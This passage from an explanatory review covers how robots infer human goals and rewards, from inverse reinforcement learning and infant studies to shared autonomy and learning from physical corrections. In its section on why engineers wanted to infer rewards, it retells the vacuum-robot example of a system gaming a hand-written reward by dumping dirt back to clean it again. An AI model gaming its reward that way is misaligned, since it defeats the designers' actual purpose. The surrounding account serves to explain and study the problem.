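# How robots infer human goals and make their own goals clear: from inverse reinforcement learning to human-robot interaction and value alignment

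## What does it mean to infer a goal, or to show one?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. A robot that works near people has to infer their goals and move in a way that lets them infer its own. Roboticists, psychologists and computer scientists use much the same mathematics for both problems. Some of them have also used it to define value alignment, the problem of making a system's behaviour serve what the people concerned want or value.

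A person and a robot are clearing a table that has two bottles side by side on it. When the person reaches out, the robot has to work out which bottle they are reaching for before their hand gets there, or its own arm will end up in the way. When the robot reaches, the person has the same problem. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) use table-clearing as their running example in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They note that most robot motion is purely functional, meaning that the arm gets to the object and does its job. That suits a robot working alone, but a person working beside it also interprets how it moves.

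### States, rewards and beliefs

A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the bottles stand, where each arm is, and whether anyone is holding anything. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as moving a hand five centimetres to the left. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from a start to an end, which for a reaching arm is the path of the hand. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state, including states that never come up on a given evening.

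A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a numerical score for how good it is. Designers often build one from features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weighted values. Suppose a table-clearing robot earns 10 points for putting a bottle away, loses 1 point for every ten centimetres its hand travels, and loses 5 for passing close to a wine glass. A detour around the glass that adds thirty centimetres loses 3 points but avoids losing 5, so the best path takes the detour. If the penalty for passing close to the glass were only 2 points, the best path would go straight past it. An observer who doesn't know the weights can therefore learn something about them from the path alone, and inferring rewards from behaviour depends on this. A goal is the simplest case, a reward function that gives points in one end state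 and nowhere else.

One path rarely settles the matter, so the observer holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible goal or reward function. Bayes' rule says how the belief should change when new evidence comes in:

P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(movement)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of a goal after seeing a movement depends on how likely the movement would be if that were the goal, and on how likely the goal was beforehand. The divisor only makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

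Suppose the robot starts out believing that the person is equally likely to reach for either of the two bottles. The person's hand then drifts left, as it would at the start of 60% of reaches for the left bottle and 20% of reaches for the right one. Multiplying each percentage by the starting probability of 0.50 gives 0.30 and 0.10, so the probability of the left bottle rises to 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the person had just asked for the right bottle, and the left one had therefore started at 0.10, the same drift would have raised it only to 0.25.

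The arithmetic is easy, but P(movement | goal) is difficult to specify because it requires a theory of how people move when they want something.

### From action to goal, and from goal to action

Psychologists had been working on that theory for some time. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, distinguish two inferences that people make when they watch each other: working out what an action is for, and working out which action would achieve a given goal. In ordinary life, people constantly alternate between the two. In one of their examples, someone who sees a friend busy with water and a cup may conclude that she is making coffee, and will then expect her to reach for the coffee. If she reaches for the box of tea bags instead, the observer revises the inferred goal.

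There is no unique answer when we infer a goal from an action, or an action from a goal. A friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and the pouring looks the same in each case. Someone who wants a cup of coffee can get one in countless ways, including by first planting a coffee bush. Csibra and Gergely call both inferences inverse problems, meaning that the available information does not determine the solution. Vision is also an inverse problem, since infinitely many arrangements of solid objects cast the same flat image on the eye. The visual system resolves the ambiguity by making assumptions, for instance that light comes from above. An observer of actions needs assumptions too, and the conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions.

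Csibra and Gergely compare three ways an observer might infer an actor's goal. The observer can assume that an action will lead where it led last time. This is fast, but it doesn't help with new actions, and it can't distinguish the goal from an action's other usual effects. For example, running makes people sweat, but a man running towards a bus stop is probably not trying to sweat. The observer can also imagine being in the actor's place, which works well between people, because their bodies and preferences are alike, but badly when the actor is not human. Finally, the observer can assume that the actor takes the most efficient route to its goal that the circumstances allow. This assumption extends to non-human actors, which makes it the natural one for robots, but it is slower to apply and requires the observer to know the circumstances. For example, a robot may have to swing its arm because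 its elbow has a limited range, and a person who doesn't know about the limit may take the swing as a sign of where the arm is going.

Dragan and Srinivasa built their account of robot motion on the two directions of inference. They call motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Motion can be predictable without being legible. If two bottles are close together, an observer would expect a robot going for one of them to reach straight for it, but for much of the way that reach is also consistent with going for the other.

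### The expectation of efficiency

Psychologists call the assumption of efficiency the principle of rational action. Gergely and Csibra (2003) state it in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* as the principle that actions serve to bring about goal states by the most efficient means available. They argue that one-year-olds apply this principle before they can reason about anyone's beliefs or desires. Infants cannot report what they expect, so the experiments measure how long they look, assuming that they look longer at unexpected events.

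The founding study is by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched an animation of a small ball jumping over a barrier to reach a larger ball, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed the small ball either making the same jump or rolling straight to its target. The infants looked longer at the jump, although novelty alone would have drawn them to the straight path. A control group that had first seen the barrier behind the small ball, where jumping served no purpose, showed no such preference. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reviews this study and a follow-up that found the same pattern at nine months. Liu and Spelke (2016) ran three experiments with 60 six-month-olds and concluded that infants of that age expect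 agents to act efficiently.

Infants also seem to infer goals from actions. In another animation that Csibra describes, a big ball follows a small one, detours around a gap too narrow for it, and leaves the screen without catching the small ball. Twelve-month-olds who later saw the end of the chase looked longer when the big ball rolled past the small one than when it stopped beside it, as though they had inferred that it was trying to catch the small one. Imitation gives evidence that does not depend on looking times. Most 14-month-olds who saw an adult switch on a light with her forehead copied her, but only a minority did when her hands were busy holding a blanket around her shoulders, presumably because they could see why she had used her forehead and their own hands were free.

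In an experiment similar to the example of the table with two bottles, Amanda Woodward showed six-month-olds a hand repeatedly grasping one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the same place as before and took the other toy. Csibra cautions that this result shows that infants connect a hand with an object, but not that they understand the hand moved in order to get it.

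Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, a student thesis that reviews this literature, describes an experiment in which six-and-a-half-month-old infants treated a human and a humanoid robot as goal-directed, but not a moving box. A later study found the same effect with a box that varied its detours. Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, tested 32 infants aged 14 months on their expectations about shared tasks. The infants looked longer when two agents each acted efficiently but their combined effort was wasteful.

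These effects are real on average but not large. Wik pooled 15 papers with 1,020 infants and found a standardised effect of 0.43 where the agent had first acted efficiently and no effect in the control conditions, but he also found signs that journals had favoured positive results. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, analysed 76 studies with 1,899 infants and put the effect of an unexpected event at 0.29, or about two extra seconds of looking. Their figure combines studies of agents with studies of physical objects, such as balls that hover in mid-air, so it does not measure the expectation of efficiency alone. They also found that infants' response to unexpected events is separate from their response to things that merely look new, which answers an old objection to the method. Their tests for publication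 bias gave conflicting results.

*Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), a replication across several laboratories, tested whether infants look ahead to the object that a hand will grasp after the objects have changed places. The infants anticipated the hand's old path rather than its goal. Noticing afterwards that an action did not fit expectations is apparently easier than predicting it in time, and a person sharing a table with a robot needs to predict its actions. That person will normally be an adult, so the infant studies support the general idea but leave details open, including what "efficient" means. It could mean the shortest path, the least effort, or the most room around the glasses. Dragan and Srinivasa represent efficiency by a cost function that the observer expects the robot to minimise, and they name finding the right one for each observer as a key challenge.

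Still, the assumption that people mostly act efficiently supplies the missing term in Bayes' rule, the probability of a movement given a goal. The more efficiently a movement reaches a goal, the more probable it is under that goal, so a hand that swings wide to the left is poor evidence that the person is reaching for the bottle on the right.

### Why engineers wanted to infer rewards

Guessing which bottle someone wants does not require a full reward function. Researchers became interested in inferring one because of a problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Someone has to write the reward function first, and rewards written by hand go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells the standard example, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 2010 textbook. A designer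 rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to repeatedly clean up the dirt and dump it back on the floor. Rewarding a clean floor instead of the act of cleaning would fix this fault, but the designer has to foresee it, and more complex tasks will have others.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this worry in a lecture in December 1959, before the field existed. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener was equally concerned about speed. Checkers programs of the day could already beat their own programmers after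 10 to 20 hours of play, and if a machine acts faster than people can follow, it may be too late to correct it by the time they understand what it is doing. In that case, he wrote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He attributed the danger to incomplete communication about the purpose between two agencies foreign to each other, a description that also fits a person and a robot reaching for the same bottle.

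Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids the need to write a reward function by hand. The machine instead infers the function from the behaviour of someone who already acts on it. The inferred function still describes the person's goal. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that the person wants coffee, but it should not want coffee for itself.

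The main ideas developed over eighteen years. Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell defined it as the problem of using measurements of an actor's behaviour over time to determine which reward function the actor is optimising. In 2009, the cognitive scientist Chris Baker and his colleagues modelled people's understanding of actions as inverse planning, which means reasoning back from actions to the goal that would have produced them. In 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa reversed the inference by having the robot choose the motion that would lead an observer to infer its goal correctly. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person and robot as players in a cooperative game, in which both receive the person's reward but only the person knows what it is.

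## How can a machine work out what someone wants from what they do?

The simplest theory of how people pursue what they want is that they do it perfectly. Ng and Russell adopted this theory in 2000. Their observer knows every state, every action and the chance that each action leads from one state to another, but not the reward function. Together with the reward function and a discount factor, these make up a Markov decision process. The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point one step away counts for 0.9 points now, and a point two steps away for 0.81.

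### Which rewards would make this behaviour optimal?

Call the action that the person takes in each state a₁. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, gives Ng and Russell's condition for that behaviour to be optimal:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and each P is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under one action. The expression (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the person collects by starting there and continuing to act as observed. Multiplying those values by a table P gives the average value of the states an action leads to. So the condition requires that, in every state, the observed action leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse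 Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition in a few lines. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the person does next, so it cancels, and only the next states matter.

An example with a two-room flat shows how little this constrains the rewards. At every step the person can go to either room, and they always choose the kitchen. Let K be the reward for a step in the kitchen and S the reward for a step in the study, with γ = 0.9. Always staying in the kitchen brings K + 0.9K + 0.81K + … = 10K. Spending the first step in the study and the rest in the kitchen brings S + 9K. The behaviour is optimal if 10K ≥ S + 9K, which simplifies to K ≥ S.

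So the observer learns only that the kitchen is worth at least as much as the study. Rewards of 1 and 0 would explain the behaviour, and so would 100 and 99, −1 and −5, or 0 and 0. If the reward is zero everywhere, all behaviour is optimal, so this reward function fits whatever the person does.

To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell favoured rewards under which the observed action beats the next best action by a wide margin. They limited the size of the rewards so that the margin couldn't grow forever. They also penalised larger rewards in a way that leaves most states with a reward of exactly zero. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can then find the best candidate efficiently. In the two-room flat, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the margin is widest when the kitchen is worth 1 and the study −1. That is a reasonable guess, but nothing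 the person did shows that they dislike the study. Ng and Russell presented these criteria as heuristics and accepted that others might be useful.

### Doing as well as the demonstrator

A machine that only has to do a task well may not need to identify which candidate goal is right. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with motorway driving, where people trade off speed, following distance, choice of lane and other factors. They remark that they can drive competently but couldn't confidently write down how much weight to give each factor, which is harder than showing someone how to drive.

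Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They define a policy's feature expectations as the total of each feature it accumulates over time, with later steps discounted, averaged over many runs. The policy's value is the weighted sum of these expectations, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under any weights. Suppose that a person clearing a table moves their hand 60 centimetres per bottle on average, and passes close to a wine glass once in every ten bottles. A robot with the same two averages does as well as the person, whether the penalty for passing close to the glass is 5 points or 500. If the two lists of feature expectations are instead within a distance ε of each other, and the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1, the policies' values differ by at most ε.

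To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes the weights under which the demonstrator beats it by the widest margin. It then works out the best policy for those weights, adds it to a collection, and computes new weights under which the demonstrator beats everything in the collection. It repeats this until no weights give the demonstrator an advantage of more than ε. A mixture of the collected policies, which picks one at random with suitable probabilities at the start of each run, then comes close enough to the demonstrator's feature expectations.

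In a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, where moves failed 30% of the time, this method approached the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. Methods that copied the demonstrator's actions directly needed far more. Abbeel and Ng's general guarantee also requires many more demonstrations. With ten features, it takes about 12,000 to be 95% sure that the method will fall short of the demonstrator by no more than a tenth of the largest possible total reward.

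They also tried a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. A "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, and a "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies imitated all five styles, although a person chose each policy by inspection from those the algorithm produced. For the nice style, both the demonstrator and the learned policy spent 60% of the time in the right lane.

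The weights behind those policies are less trustworthy. In one style, the demonstrator always stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, which gives no evidence about whether the left lane is better than the right, but the fitted weights favored the left lane (−0.28) over the right (−0.51). Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. This doesn't matter if the robot will drive on the same road in place of the demonstrator, but it is a problem if the robot has to predict what the person will do when the middle lane is closed, or help them do it.

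### Allowing for mistakes

People also make mistakes, and a strict test of optimality makes no allowance for them. If the person in the flat goes to the study once by accident and to the kitchen every other time, only rewards that make the two rooms equally good pass the test. Ng and Russell named imperfect behaviour as an important problem for later work.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the strict test with a probability. They treat the person as noisily rational, which means that better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

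P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. To get probabilities, the observer divides the result for each action by the sum of the results for all available actions. The value of an action includes everything that follows from it, assuming the person acts well from then on. The rationality parameter β measures how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. The observer can use this formula to calculate P(movement | goal) in Bayes' rule.

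In the two-bottle example, each bottle is equally likely to be the goal at first. The person makes a reach that is worth 2 if they want the left bottle and 1 if they want the right one. The other possible reach is worth 1 if they want the left bottle and 2 if they want the right one. With β = 1, someone who wants the left bottle makes the observed reach with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹), which is 0.73, and someone who wants the right bottle makes it with probability 0.27. Because the two goals started out equally likely, the probability that the person wants the left bottle rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

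| β | Chance that the person picks the better reach | Belief in the left bottle after one such reach | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

Each reach for the left bottle multiplies the odds that it is the goal by e to the power β, so one action from a person with β = 3 is as informative as three from a person with β = 1. The actions of someone who acts at random carry no information. A robot that assumes β = 3 when the true value is 1 will be 95% sure of the goal after a single reach, even though such a person reaches for the wrong bottle 27% of the time.

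The formula uses β only to multiply value, so doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β. An observer who knows neither the rewards nor β therefore can't tell a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones.

Ramachandran and Amir apply the formula to whole reward functions as well as to single goals. They multiply the probabilities of the actions together, which is valid if the person follows a fixed policy and isn't exploring to learn about the surroundings. The result is a probability distribution over all the reward functions that might explain the behaviour. They show why a distribution is needed with an example in which the best action in one state leads back to that state 40% of the time and to each of two others 30% of the time. A high reward in any of the three states would explain the action, so choosing a single explanation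 would be a guess.

The initial belief can favour rewards near zero if most states probably have no reward, or a few high rewards among many low ones if the task is to reach a goal. Ng and Russell's earlier method is a special case. When the person's policy is optimal and fully known, the method picks the most probable reward function under a particular initial belief that favours small rewards.

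Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot with such a belief minimizes its expected loss by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and following the best policy for that average. The proof assumes the belief stays fixed, so it leaves out anything the robot could gain by watching for longer or by asking.

They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were simulated agents with deliberate flaws. One had stopped learning before it found the best policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's, and its policies lost less reward. This supports the claim that the method tolerates imperfect behaviour, but the agents' flaws were simple, and people's mistakes may be quite different.

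### Choosing a route

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) showed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that applying the exponential formula one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose that three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, and the other two share a road at first and divide later. A model that scores each action by the best outcome that can follow it gives each of the two roads out of A a probability of 50%. The first route therefore gets 50%, and the other two get 25% each. The model gives the same three routes different probabilities when the driver travels from B to A.

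Ziebart and colleagues apply the formula to the whole route instead:

P(route) ∝ exp(total reward along the route)

Now each of the three routes has a probability of one third. This formula can also be derived by asking how to choose among the many patterns of behaviour that match a demonstrator's feature expectations. The principle of maximum entropy selects the pattern that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows, which avoids adding preferences that the match doesn't require. The formula has no separate β because fitting sets the scale of the weights, so drivers who choose erratically get small weights.

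The algorithm fits the weights by comparing the demonstrators' total for each feature with the total the model predicts. If the drivers used more miles of interstate than predicted, the algorithm raises the weight on interstate miles. It stops when the two totals agree for every feature, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies. When each action has only one possible outcome, as a turn at a junction does, the fitting problem has a single peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

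Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 12 weeks of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. After fitting the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, and on 53.0% of trips the two routes matched over at least 90% of the distance. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4% and 43.1%. The action-by-action model reached 77.7% and 50.8% at its best, so most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences, and scoring whole routes added one or two percentage points. A method that looked for the widest margin, in the tradition of Ng and Russell, did worse than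 both models, at 75.3% and 46.6%. Ziebart and colleagues note that such methods have trouble when no single reward function makes the observed behaviour clearly the best, as is usual with real drivers.

The same model can predict where a driver is going. For each possible destination, it compares the routes still open from the driver's current position with those that were open at the start. Driving a long way west would be wasted effort if the destination were in the east, so eastern destinations become improbable. In one example, two western destinations remained, and the path so far fit both almost equally well, so the model split the probability between them mainly according to how often drivers went to each.

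### Do people infer goals this way?

The taxi study tested predictions about what drivers do, but a robot that has to make its goals clear also needs to predict what an observer will conclude. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) studied how observers reach such conclusions. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall rising from the bottom edge and three possible goals marked A, B and C. The participants had been told that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the position of C, the dot's path, the moment of the pause and whether the wall had a gap that the dot could pass through.

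Baker and colleagues compared the ratings, averaged over participants, with the predictions of four models. Three of them use inverse planning and assume a noisily rational agent that is penalised for every step until it reaches its goal. The simplest gives the agent one fixed goal, so it can explain a detour only by a low β. The second lets the agent change its goal along the way, and the third allows it a subgoal, such as posting a letter before going home. The fourth model is a rule of thumb that uses only the latest step and takes the goal to be whatever the agent has just moved towards.

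The model with changing goals matched people's ratings best. It fit best with β = 2 and a 25% chance that the goal would change after each step. With a 0% chance it would have been the same as the fixed-goal model, and with a 100% chance the same as the rule of thumb, so the participants behaved as though earlier steps counted, but less than recent ones.

One comparison shows why the whole path matters. Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right corners, beyond the wall. When the wall was solid, the shortest way to either goal went over the top of it, and people rated A and B about equally until the dot had passed the wall and turned towards one of them. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went over the top, people had largely ruled out B by the seventh step, well before the dot turned. An agent that wanted B would have gone through the gap. The participants inferred the goal from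 a path the dot had not taken, as the assumption of efficiency predicts.

In two further experiments, people judged an agent's earlier goal in hindsight and predicted its next moves. From all three experiments, Baker and colleagues concluded that people's judgements in these mazes are approximately rational, and that people switch between simple and complex ideas of a goal to suit the situation. The mazes leave out much that makes real inference hard. The dot could see everything, so people didn't have to consider whether it was mistaken about where the gap was, and the three possible goals were marked on the screen. The experimenters also averaged the ratings, so the good fit for the group may not hold for each person in it.

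### What no amount of watching can settle

Some questions about the reward function remain unanswered even if the observer has the right model of the person, knows β, and has watched long enough to know exactly how often the person takes each action in each state.

In the two-room flat, suppose each room has an arbitrary number h, say 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the study. At each step, we add to the person's reward 0.9 times the number of the room they will be in next, minus the number of the room they are in now. Going from the study to the kitchen then earns an extra 4.5 points, staying in the kitchen loses 0.5, and leaving it for the study loses 5. Although these additions make the person seem to like the kitchen a lot, they don't make any choice better or worse relative to another, because their discounted total is always minus the number of the starting room. For example, someone who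 starts in the kitchen and stays there loses 0.5 points at every step, which comes to 5 after discounting. Someone who leaves at once and stays in the study loses 5 points immediately and nothing afterwards. A perfect planner would therefore behave exactly as before, and so would a noisily rational one.

Any set of numbers h would do, so infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The differences between them matter when the surroundings change. If a new door means that the action "go to the kitchen" now leads to the study, a robot that has learned a reward of 4.5 for that action will be wrong about what the person wants.

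*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes all the reward functions that lead to a given policy, for agents that are noisily rational in much the same sense as Ziebart's drivers. It shows that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. A second discount factor helps because the additions above cancel only for a person whose γ is 0.9, but in practice it is easier to change a person's environment than how patient they are.

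Rearranging a room can help show what a person wants when their first choice leaves it unclear. Suppose the kitchen has a coffee machine and a heater, worth c and w to the person, and the study has neither. The person goes to the kitchen, which shows that c + w ≥ 0, but they might want the warmth and dislike the smell of coffee. Someone then moves the coffee machine to the study, and the person goes there, which shows that c ≥ w. On its own, this could also mean that the person dislikes coffee but dislikes the heater even more. Adding the two inequalities gives 2c ≥ 0, so the person does not dislike coffee. Woodward's experiment with infants relied on the same idea when the two toys changed places. Even observing many environments doesn't fully determine the reward, because adding a constant to the reward for every step of a task that never ends doesn't change behaviour in any of them.

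### Rewards without hand-picked features

All of these methods need someone to choose the features, and no weights can make up for leaving out something that the person cares about. Later researchers let neural networks learn the reward function from raw descriptions of the situation. The Gradient cites work by Markus Wulfmeier and his colleagues on planning paths, and by Chelsea Finn and her colleagues on robot control. With neural networks, the designer no longer has to choose the features, but many more reward functions are possible, so the ambiguity grows.

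*Inverse RL*, Toussaint's (2024) lecture for a robotics course in Berlin, covers the methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Ziebart and colleagues, as well as a more recent one, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, one network learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the machine's, while the machine learns to behave so that the network can't tell them apart. The version by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) builds the ambiguity into the network, which computes g + γh(next state) − h(current state). The h terms have the same form as the additions in the two-room flat, and they are meant to capture whatever is particular to the surroundings, leaving g as the reward. Behaviour in one environment isn't enough to separate g from the h terms, because moving an amount from h to g leaves the sum unchanged. The designer therefore has to add a restriction, such as letting g depend only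 on the current state.

Toussaint ends with methods that no longer require the person to be able to perform the task. Instead, the person sees two short stretches of behaviour and chooses the better one. This helps with tasks such as a backflip, which few people can demonstrate but most can recognise when it is done well. The probability that the person chooses the first stretch is exp(its total reward) divided by the sum of exp(total reward) for both stretches. This is the noisily rational formula again, with β = 1 and two options.

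## How do robots use these inferences while they work with people?

A robot that is helping someone has to act while it is still unsure what they want, whereas Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to completed trips, and the participants in Baker and colleagues' experiments only had to watch a dot. The robot's movements also affect what the person does next, so it has to interpret behaviour that it helped to cause.

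### Sharing control of a robot arm

People who can't use their own arms can operate a robotic one with a joystick, but the joystick typically controls only two directions of movement at a time. To reach a bottle and turn the hand to grasp it, the person has to keep switching which movements the joystick controls. In shared autonomy, the robot infers the goal from the person's commands and helps move the arm. Such assistance dates back at least to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for handling radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's commands were imprecise.

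Dragan, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, her doctoral thesis from 2015, shows that the many designs since then can all be written as a weighted average of two motions:

executed motion = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's motion towards the predicted goal

She and Srinivasa introduced this description in 2012 and call it policy blending. At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. They argue that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. With D = 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 when the hand is 30 cm from the bottle, and 0.75 when it is 10 cm away.

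The designer still has to decide how much the robot should help at a given level of confidence. Dragan compared a timid mode, in which α rises with confidence but the robot never fully takes over, with an aggressive mode, in which the robot takes over as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. Eight students steered a robot arm by moving their own bodies in front of a tracking camera, and had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half the trials, the experimenters told the robot which object was the goal. In the other half, the robot assumed the goal was whichever object was nearer, so it was wrong until the student steered it closer to the other one.

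A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds to a trial, and placing the object at the edge of the student's reach added 22.9 seconds. Aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer than timid help overall, but only because the robot was wrong so often. When the object was hard to reach and the robot was right, all eight students were faster with aggressive help. Dragan estimates that aggressive help saves time if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time, though a sample of eight is too small for a precise estimate.

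The students mostly preferred the faster mode, but they disagreed about easy tasks where the robot was right. Some chose timid help for these tasks, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the arm's movements in the aggressive mode without noticing that they were no longer steering it.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that blends in this way gives little help until it is confident about a single goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, point out that some movements are useful whatever the goal is. Their robot keeps a probability for every goal and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

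expected cost of an action = sum over all goals of P(goal) × cost of taking the action and then finishing the task, if that is the goal

Suppose two bottles stand 60 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 20 cm to the left and the other 20 cm to the right, and the robot tries to minimize the distance its hand still has to travel. Moving 10 cm straight ahead leaves 53.9 cm to either bottle. Moving 10 cm directly towards the left bottle leaves 53.2 cm to that bottle and 55.6 cm to the other. If the person is equally likely to want either bottle, the second move leaves an average of 54.4 cm, so the robot should move straight ahead. Once the probability that the person wants the left bottle reaches 0.9, that average falls to 53.5 cm and the robot should head for the left bottle.

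The calculation assumes the goal will become known at the next step, which is why researchers call it hindsight optimisation. An exact solution would also account for what the robot could learn from each action, but computing it takes far too long for a moving arm. With the approximation, the robot never chooses an action in order to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues think this suits shared autonomy, because the person is already giving commands continuously and would probably find it frustrating if the robot kept testing them.

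The robot infers the goal with Ziebart and colleagues' exponential formula, using only the person's commands as evidence. If it also counted the arm's movements, it would move towards the most likely goal, treat that movement as further evidence for the goal, and become more confident even if the person did nothing.

Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make a robot grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with blending and once with hindsight optimisation. They were faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joysticks less. But when asked whether they would like to use each method, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave hindsight optimisation an average of 4.1 and blending 4.9. This difference was not statistically significant, but they did feel significantly more in control with blending. One participant had become faster with practice but still disliked "feeling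 it has a mind of its own". Some of those who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object, whereas those who preferred blending often steered against the robot.

People ranked hindsight optimisation above blending when the task was harder. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes an experiment in which 22 able-bodied people used a joystick to line up a robot's fork with one of three bites of food. They made five attempts with each of four methods: no assistance, blending, hindsight optimisation, and full automation, in which the robot chose the bite itself. They were faster and succeeded more often with hindsight optimisation than with blending or no assistance. Eight of them never had to switch modes.

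Blending was not significantly faster or more successful than no assistance. For 69% of the time, the robot was too unsure of the goal to help, and the hardest step, turning the fork to face down, came at the beginning. Full automation was the fastest method, but opinions of it varied widely, and one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

Participants felt less in control the more the robot did, yet they preferred the more active of the two kinds of shared control. People seem willing to give up some control if the robot helps with the part they find difficult. Those who depend on such an arm every day may feel differently from these participants, who could all feed themselves.

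The same calculation can keep a robot out of someone's way. In another experiment in the 2017 paper, people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the tops, and the two had to avoid working on the same box. One version of the robot stamped the boxes in a random order. Another predicted the person's next box, chose a different one and stopped tracking the person. A third version, which used hindsight optimisation, kept updating its prediction as it moved, and its hand spent less time within 8 cm of the person's.

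### Treating a push as evidence

In the experiments above, the robot works out which object the person wants, but it does not learn how they want the task done. If its arm passes too close to a wine glass, a person nearby may push the arm away. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance. They yield safely but return to their original path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrongly. Their robot treats the push as evidence about the reward function the person has in mind, and changes what it does for the rest of the task.

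A push lasts only a moment, so the robot first has to estimate the whole path that the person would prefer, for instance by smoothly bending the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push. It can then compare the features of the two paths and adjust the weight of each feature:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature total on the corrected path − feature total on the planned path)

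This adjustment makes the corrected path more probable relative to the planned one under the noisily rational formula. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm adjusts its weights in much the same way.

Suppose that the table-clearing robot loses 1 point for every 10 centimetres of travel and 2 points for passing close to the glass, so it goes straight past the glass. A person pushes the arm onto the 30-centimetre detour, which adds three units of distance and removes one close pass. With a step size of 0.2, the weight on distance changes from −1 to −0.4, and the weight on passing close to the glass changes from −2 to −2.2.

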